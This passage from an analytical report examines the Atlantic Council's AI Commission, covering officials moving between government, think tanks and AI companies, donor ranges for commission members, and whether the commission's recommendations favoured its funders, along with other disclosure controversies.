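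Section 207 restricts what officials can do after they leave government. They may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for anyone during their first year out, and for a few of the most senior, the ban lasts two years. President Biden issued an order requiring his appointees to accept stricter limits, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

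These rules suit officials who come from defense contractors better than those who come from think tanks. A national strategy has no specific parties, so the impartiality rule did not prevent Brooking from working on one. The rule covers an official's former employer but not that employer's donors, so a Council employee who becomes an official has no automatic duty to step aside when a company that funds the Council seeks a contract. It is less clear how the rule applies to unpaid nonresident fellows.

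People who join a think tank from government have even more freedom. They can publish recommendations and speak at events immediately. The one-year limit for senior executive branch officials allows them to brief Congress, but not to privately ask their old department for a decision on the think tank's behalf.

### The arguments for and against the revolving door

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that scrutinizes executive branch appointments, has made the most detailed recent case against such moves in AI. Its report *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) identifies more than 100 senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry. The report counts moves to companies, investors, consultants and industry groups, but not to the Atlantic Council.

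OpenAI hired 22 former Biden officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Montgomery is one of the nine at Meta. The group argues that former officials give companies inside knowledge that helps them win contracts and weaken regulation. It also worries that these people will return to government, since they are likely candidates for jobs in the next Democratic administration. It wants that administration to keep them out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement.

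The tracker is good evidence that AI companies want former officials. It is weaker evidence about how unusual this is, because the researchers searched for people who had gone to AI firms and did not report what share of all senior Biden officials these people make up. A hire also doesn't prove that a company got a better rule or contract. The group's concern also applies to the Council, because a commission gives former officials who now work for companies another way to reach their old colleagues.

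Defenders of these moves reply that government needs people who understand the technology and cannot easily find them. The AI Commission wrote that public institutions need AI talent to govern, buy and use AI. The Pentagon's AI office has struggled to keep such people. In June 2024, Axios reported Skaluba's appointment there along with three others. Two of those three had left by the following spring, amid an exodus described in DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. Later that year, a Pentagon official trying to rebuild the staff said it was "really hard right now" because AI experts could earn so much in private industry (Vincent (2025), in *DOD CDAO Douglas Matty departing to work on Golden Dome*).

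Think tanks can also keep experts working on policy while their party is out of power. This fairly describes what the Council did for deBlanc-Knowles, and a strict ban on moves between think tanks and government would probably have kept some capable people out of government. The argument is less convincing for nonresident fellows such as Andersen, who worked for a consulting company between government jobs and mainly got a title and a place to publish from the Council. The need for expertise also doesn't justify leaving a person's former jobs out of a commission's membership list.

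### What a list of careers cannot show

The eleven people in the table held prominent jobs, and the Council or their later employers publicized their moves, so they are not a random sample. A proper count would start with everyone who held a technology position at the Council in a given year, including those who never entered government, and follow them for several years. Without such a count, it is impossible to tell whether a tenth or half of them became officials.

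The count would then need to be compared with those of other think tanks to show whether the Council sends more or fewer people into government than its rivals do. Brookings published its own list of experts who joined the Biden administration, which includes both full-time and nonresident fellows. Alexei Bulazel followed almost the same path as Andersen through a different think tank. He worked on cyber policy at the National Security Council until 2021, spent the next four years at Oracle, held a nonresident fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation, and then returned to the National Security Council in a senior cyber role (HSToday's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role*).

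Even a high rate would not prove that the Council got anyone a job. Bossert, Skaluba and Andersen had all worked in the executive branch before they came to the Council, and Hamin had worked in a Senate office. Think tanks and administrations both hire such people partly because they know the government. A fairer test would compare people from the Council with former officials of similar rank who spent the same years at a company or university.

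## Donors, conflicts of interest and disclosure

The Council relies on gifts and grants, and many of its donors have a stake in the policies it writes about. A conflict of interest arises when someone whose job is to give independent advice also has a reason to please a particular party. It can exist even if the advice is sound and nobody behaves improperly, so the usual remedy is to tell readers about it.

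The Council's main disclosure is its honor roll, a yearly list of donors grouped by size of gift. The latest edition, *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), came out in April 2026 and covers cash the Council received during 2025.

### The AI Commission's members as donors

Eighteen organizations outside the Council had a representative on the AI Commission. Eight of them appear on the 2025 list, by name or through a parent company or affiliate. Amazon.com, the parent of Amazon Web Services (AWS), made a separate gift. The table lists these gifts alongside those in the Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024).

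| Donor | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $100,000–249,999 | $500,000–999,999 |
| Amazon.com | $250,000–499,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Accenture | $250,000–499,999 | $250,000–499,999 |
| Google | $500,000–999,999 | $250,000–499,999 |
| Meta | $1 million or more | $100,000–249,999 |
| Microsoft | Not listed | $100,000–249,999 |
| Snowflake | Not listed | $100,000–249,999 |
| Paladin Capital Group | Not listed | $100,000–249,999 |
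| Nvidia | Not listed | $50,000–99,999 |
| Salesforce | $25,000–49,999 | Not listed |

Based on the 2025 donor ranges, the commissioners' organizations gave the Council between $1.55 million and about $3.35 million. That is less than 8% of all donations, since donors in the four highest bands alone gave at least $43 million. Ten of the 18 organizations, including Anthropic, AMD, Cisco and Arista Networks, are not on the donor list. These figures exclude Siemens Energy, which is on the list, because it is a separate company from Siemens USA, which had the seat.

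The Council does not state on the list what any gift was for, so outsiders cannot tie this money to the commission. The commission began work only in October 2025, and some of the companies may have given earlier in the year for something else. Gifts from 2026, when the commission did most of its work, should appear in spring 2027, almost a year after its report. The Council thanked many people in the report's acknowledgments but named no donors. It did identify the corporate supporters of the 2020–21 GeoTech Commission.

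Some funders publish the missing details. The MacArthur Foundation's page on its grants to the Council, *Atlantic Council of the United States*, lists $30,000 in 2024 for policy analysis and a public event on AI and national security. That is enough detail for a reader to compare the gift with the work it paid for.

Meta's giving fell by at least three quarters between 2023 and 2025, and Google's also dropped. Meta was not in the top band of the Atlantic Council's *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023) either, so 2023 may have been an unusual year for Meta. The organizations in the table gave a total of at least $2.1 million in 2023, two years before the commission existed, so they had reasons other than the commission to support the Council. But Microsoft, Nvidia, Snowflake and Paladin are on the 2025 list and not the 2023 one. Their gifts, worth between $350,000 and $850,000, would fit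 with companies starting to donate around the time they joined the commission, though some may have started in 2024.

Two federal departments and a grantmaker were among the largest donors with an interest in AI policy. The Defense Department, the State Department and Coefficient Giving, which was formerly called Open Philanthropy and funds work on AI risks among other causes, each gave at least $1 million in 2025. The Energy Department gave at least $250,000, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $50,000. Agencies, like companies, can benefit from a think tank's advice. The commission wanted more money for the Genesis Mission, an AI project at the Energy Department's laboratories, and wanted the United States to lead on AI safety standards through NIST.

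### Whether the recommendations favored the members

The evidence is mixed on whether the commission favored donors over members that gave nothing, and on whether it avoided proposals that would cost donors money. Both would be likely if donations had bought recommendations.

Several proposals do fit members' interests. The commission wanted export controls on chips that constrain adversaries without undermining the "commercial viability of US companies." That would presumably suit Nvidia and AMD, which sell AI chips around the world. The commission also wanted special attention for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Defense systems and telecommunications networks depend on them, and China has built large state-backed capacity in the older manufacturing processes they use. The commission therefore proposed incentives for testing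 and packaging these chips in allied countries. AMD became the leading maker of FPGAs when it bought Xilinx in 2022.

The commission also wanted federal research money for next-generation networking and partnerships that would give researchers access to networking testbeds. Cisco and Arista both sell networking equipment.

AMD, Cisco and Arista are missing from the 2025 donor list, so the proposals that most closely match particular companies' products favored commission members with no listed gift. A seat on the commission may have mattered more than a donation, since a commissioner from AMD could explain the FPGA market to the authors directly. It is also possible that these companies gave in 2026.

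Donors have more to gain from the proposals on government purchasing. The commission wanted agencies to buy AI faster and to set an example by using it widely, and Accenture, AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell to the government.

Other recommendations could cost members money or freedom:

- Federal standards, some of them mandatory, would cover transparency, incident reporting and the sorting of AI systems by risk.
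- Contracting officials would need a certification in AI, partly so that they could hold vendors to account.
- Data centers would pay the full cost of infrastructure that utilities build solely for them, which would affect AWS, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

These concessions are real but probably smaller than they appear. The commission wanted federal standards partly to reduce reliance on diverging state rules, and a large company may well prefer one demanding federal law to dozens of state laws.

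The members' interests also conflict. The commission warned in its energy chapter that selling advanced chips to adversary countries could raise prices for American companies and slow data center construction. Cloud companies that buy chips would share that worry, but the warning is awkward for Nvidia, whose H200 chips the US government approved in early 2026 for licensed export to China.

Some Council donors outside the commission also had a commercial interest in its conclusions about energy. KHNP, a South Korean nuclear operator, gave the Council at least $500,000 in 2025, and the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company gave at least $250,000. The commission nevertheless concluded that nuclear power could not expand quickly enough to meet AI's new demand for electricity. It expected solar, natural gas, onshore wind and batteries to provide nearly all the growth in US generating capacity over the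 next five years. That forecast was more favorable to Chevron and ExxonMobil, which produce natural gas and also gave to the Council.

Even a perfect match between donors' interests and a report's recommendations would not show that the donors caused them. Companies tend to support think tanks that already agree with them, and the authors may have reached the same view from the evidence. Dependence on Chinese factories for FPGAs would be a problem whether or not AMD had a commissioner. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after a donor objected, or an author's admission that a proposal was dropped to protect a gift.

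Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed think tank staff and grant managers about work on nuclear weapons and found self-censorship and, in some cases, censorship by donors, according to the Quincy Institute. One grant manager said that a recipient "knows they might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal." The study was about nuclear policy at many institutions, so it is weak evidence about the Council's AI work, but any technology program that hopes a company will renew its gift has a similar incentive.

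### Foreign governments and defense contractors

The Council received $20.8 million from foreign governments and $10.2 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute. Both totals were the highest of the 50 think tanks the institute studied. Brookings came second for foreign government money, with $17.1 million, and the Center for a New American Security came second for contractor money, with $6.6 million.

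Quincy's researchers took the figures from think tanks' own donor lists. Where a list gave a range, they counted only the low end, so the true totals are probably higher. They counted state-owned companies, NATO and the United Nations as foreign governments. They defined defense contractors as the 100 largest defense companies plus nine others, including Accenture and Palantir. The totals are a poor guide to technology funding because they count Accenture's gifts as defense money and leave out Google's and Meta's.

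The ranking also penalizes openness, because Quincy could count only disclosed gifts and 18 of the 50 think tanks disclosed almost nothing about their donors. The Council may be first partly because it publishes a detailed list. It was still first in both categories in March 2026, when Quincy's online database, the Think Tank Funding Tracker, showed $25.3 million from foreign governments and $12.8 million from contractors since 2019. The database also showed $10.8 million from the US government.

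Quincy chose these categories partly because it opposes a militarized foreign policy. Anyone can check its sums against the published donor lists, but its aims affect how it presents them. *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), a Quincy press release, was less careful about causation than the original study. It suggested that the money might explain why so many think tanks backed the US war against Iran, and called the Council a "strident supporter" of such a war.

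The Atlantic Council said in a statement on its funding that foreign governments provided 14% of its 2019 revenue, or about $5.5 million. More than half of that came from NATO allies, and the Council said it accepts no money from the Russian or Chinese governments. A committee of its board must approve any foreign government money. Under a separate policy, the Council does not let governments fund reports about themselves, and before renewing a government's grant, it must confirm that the government respected the Council's independence under the previous one.

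These rules still leave donors some room to comment on the work. Leaked emails showed that the Council let Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), comment on a draft report on US policy toward Iran. By Quincy's account, the author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. Barry Pavel, who then ran the Council's center on international security, said that the Council passes partners' opinions on to authors and that Otaiba was not the only donor to review the draft. The episode is fairly good evidence that the author was independent, but donors who see a draft early have an advantage over critics who do not, even if the author rejects most of their requests. The UAE embassy remained one of the Council's largest donors in 2025, giving at least $1 million.

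### The Council's rules on independence

The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires every donor to agree that the Council controls the content and conclusions of sponsored work. The Council says that its publications represent their authors' views and that it takes no positions as an organization. For any gift of $250 or more, it includes the condition of independence in its written acceptance letter, which staff can cite if a donor demands a change. The letter is less useful against unspoken pressure, such as an author's worry about next year's budget.

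Corporate donors can also get access to the Council that ordinary readers don't have. Quincy found that the Council offered its "strategic partners" private dinners, briefings, a yearly roundtable with its president and a relationship manager. These benefits give companies regular chances to suggest what the Council should study, though the access is to the Council rather than to government officials.

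The AI Commission went further by giving donors' employees a formal role in the work. In its statement on foreign funding, the Council wrote that donors do not "direct or influence the results of our work," but in the commission's report it thanked the commissioners for guidance that "shaped this report." Both statements can be true if commissioners from donor companies took part purely as individual experts. That is hard to accept for those who worked in government affairs or public policy, since such jobs consist largely of representing the employer. The Council had the final say over the text, but the companies still influenced it.

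### Facebook and the Digital Forensic Research Lab

The Council faced a similar problem in 2018. That May, Facebook, now Meta, announced a partnership with the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab to combat misinformation and foreign interference in elections. Facebook also gave the lab money, and Reuters reported in August that the donation, whose exact size was not public, had made the company one of the Council's biggest donors.

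The arrangement gave Facebook outside researchers who could examine suspicious accounts and explain them to the public, and it gave the lab early information about accounts Facebook was about to remove. Critics objected that a lab dependent on Facebook for money and data would struggle to judge how well the company was handling such accounts. Others doubted that a think tank with funding from NATO governments should help decide what counted as foreign propaganda.

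The Council says, as it does about other donors, that it disclosed the support and that donors do not control its findings. Facebook also made the final decisions about which accounts to remove. The lab published much of its evidence, so other researchers could check its claims about a particular network of fake accounts.

That defends individual findings well, but it defends the choice of subjects less well. A lab could be right about every fake account and still spend too little time on how Facebook's ranking of posts spreads false stories. A fair check would compare its work on Facebook with its work on platforms that gave it nothing.

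### The CNBC column

The clearest failure to disclose a conflict of interest involved the Council's president, Frederick Kempe. On January 14, 2023, he published a column on CNBC's website defending the choice of Sultan Al Jaber to lead that year's UN climate conference. Al Jaber was chief executive of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company and chairman of Masdar, a renewable energy company. Kempe had not told CNBC that both companies sponsored the Council's Global Energy Forum.

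Three days later, CNBC added an editor's note that described an "obvious conflict of interest" and said the column did not meet CNBC's standards of transparency. The Council had started adding disclosures to its website the day before. Responsible Statecraft's *DC think tank addresses undisclosed conflicts of interest* reports that the Council eventually updated three articles, one with ten separate notes. Responsible Statecraft is the Quincy Institute's magazine, but its account relies on dated corrections that CNBC and the Council posted.

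Richard Davidson, a spokesman for the Council, replied that it had been open about these donors on its website, in its annual report and on signs at the event. "Like everyone, we make mistakes, and when we do we correct them," he said. He also cited the Council's four-star rating from Charity Navigator, which evaluates nonprofits. Responsible Statecraft pointed out that groups that reveal no donors have also received four stars, so the rating is poor evidence of donor transparency. The Council still presents it as a sign of transparency on its donation page, *Help shape the future*.

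Davidson was probably right that nobody had tried to hide the sponsorship, but CNBC readers needed to see it next to the column. The Council discloses donations in an annual list, and it published the oil company's 2023 gift of between $500,000 and $999,999 in May 2024, 16 months after Kempe's column. A congressional aide reading the AI Commission's report also has to look up each commissioner's employer on a separate list to find out which are donors.

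### Anonymous donors

Quincy awards think tanks up to five stars for transparency. By its criteria, the Council's 2025 donor list earns three: one for being public, one for appearing every year and one for sorting gifts into at least four ranges. To earn all five, the Council would need to publish exact amounts and stop accepting anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more. CSIS has four stars, and Quincy gives itself four.

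The Council's policy is generally to refuse anonymous gifts, with exceptions for individuals, such as people who never disclose their charitable giving. Its 2025 donor list has 14 anonymous entries, up from nine in 2021. Five of them are for gifts of at least $250,000 each and total between $1.75 million and $3.5 million, slightly more than the combined gifts of all listed donors with ties to the AI Commission.

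If the Council followed its policy, all 14 anonymous donors are individuals, not companies or governments, but readers cannot verify this. Individuals can also have conflicts of interest. An investor with a large stake in a chipmaker, for example, may care about export controls as much as the company does. The Council could address this without naming anyone by publishing each anonymous donor's industry and the program that received the money.
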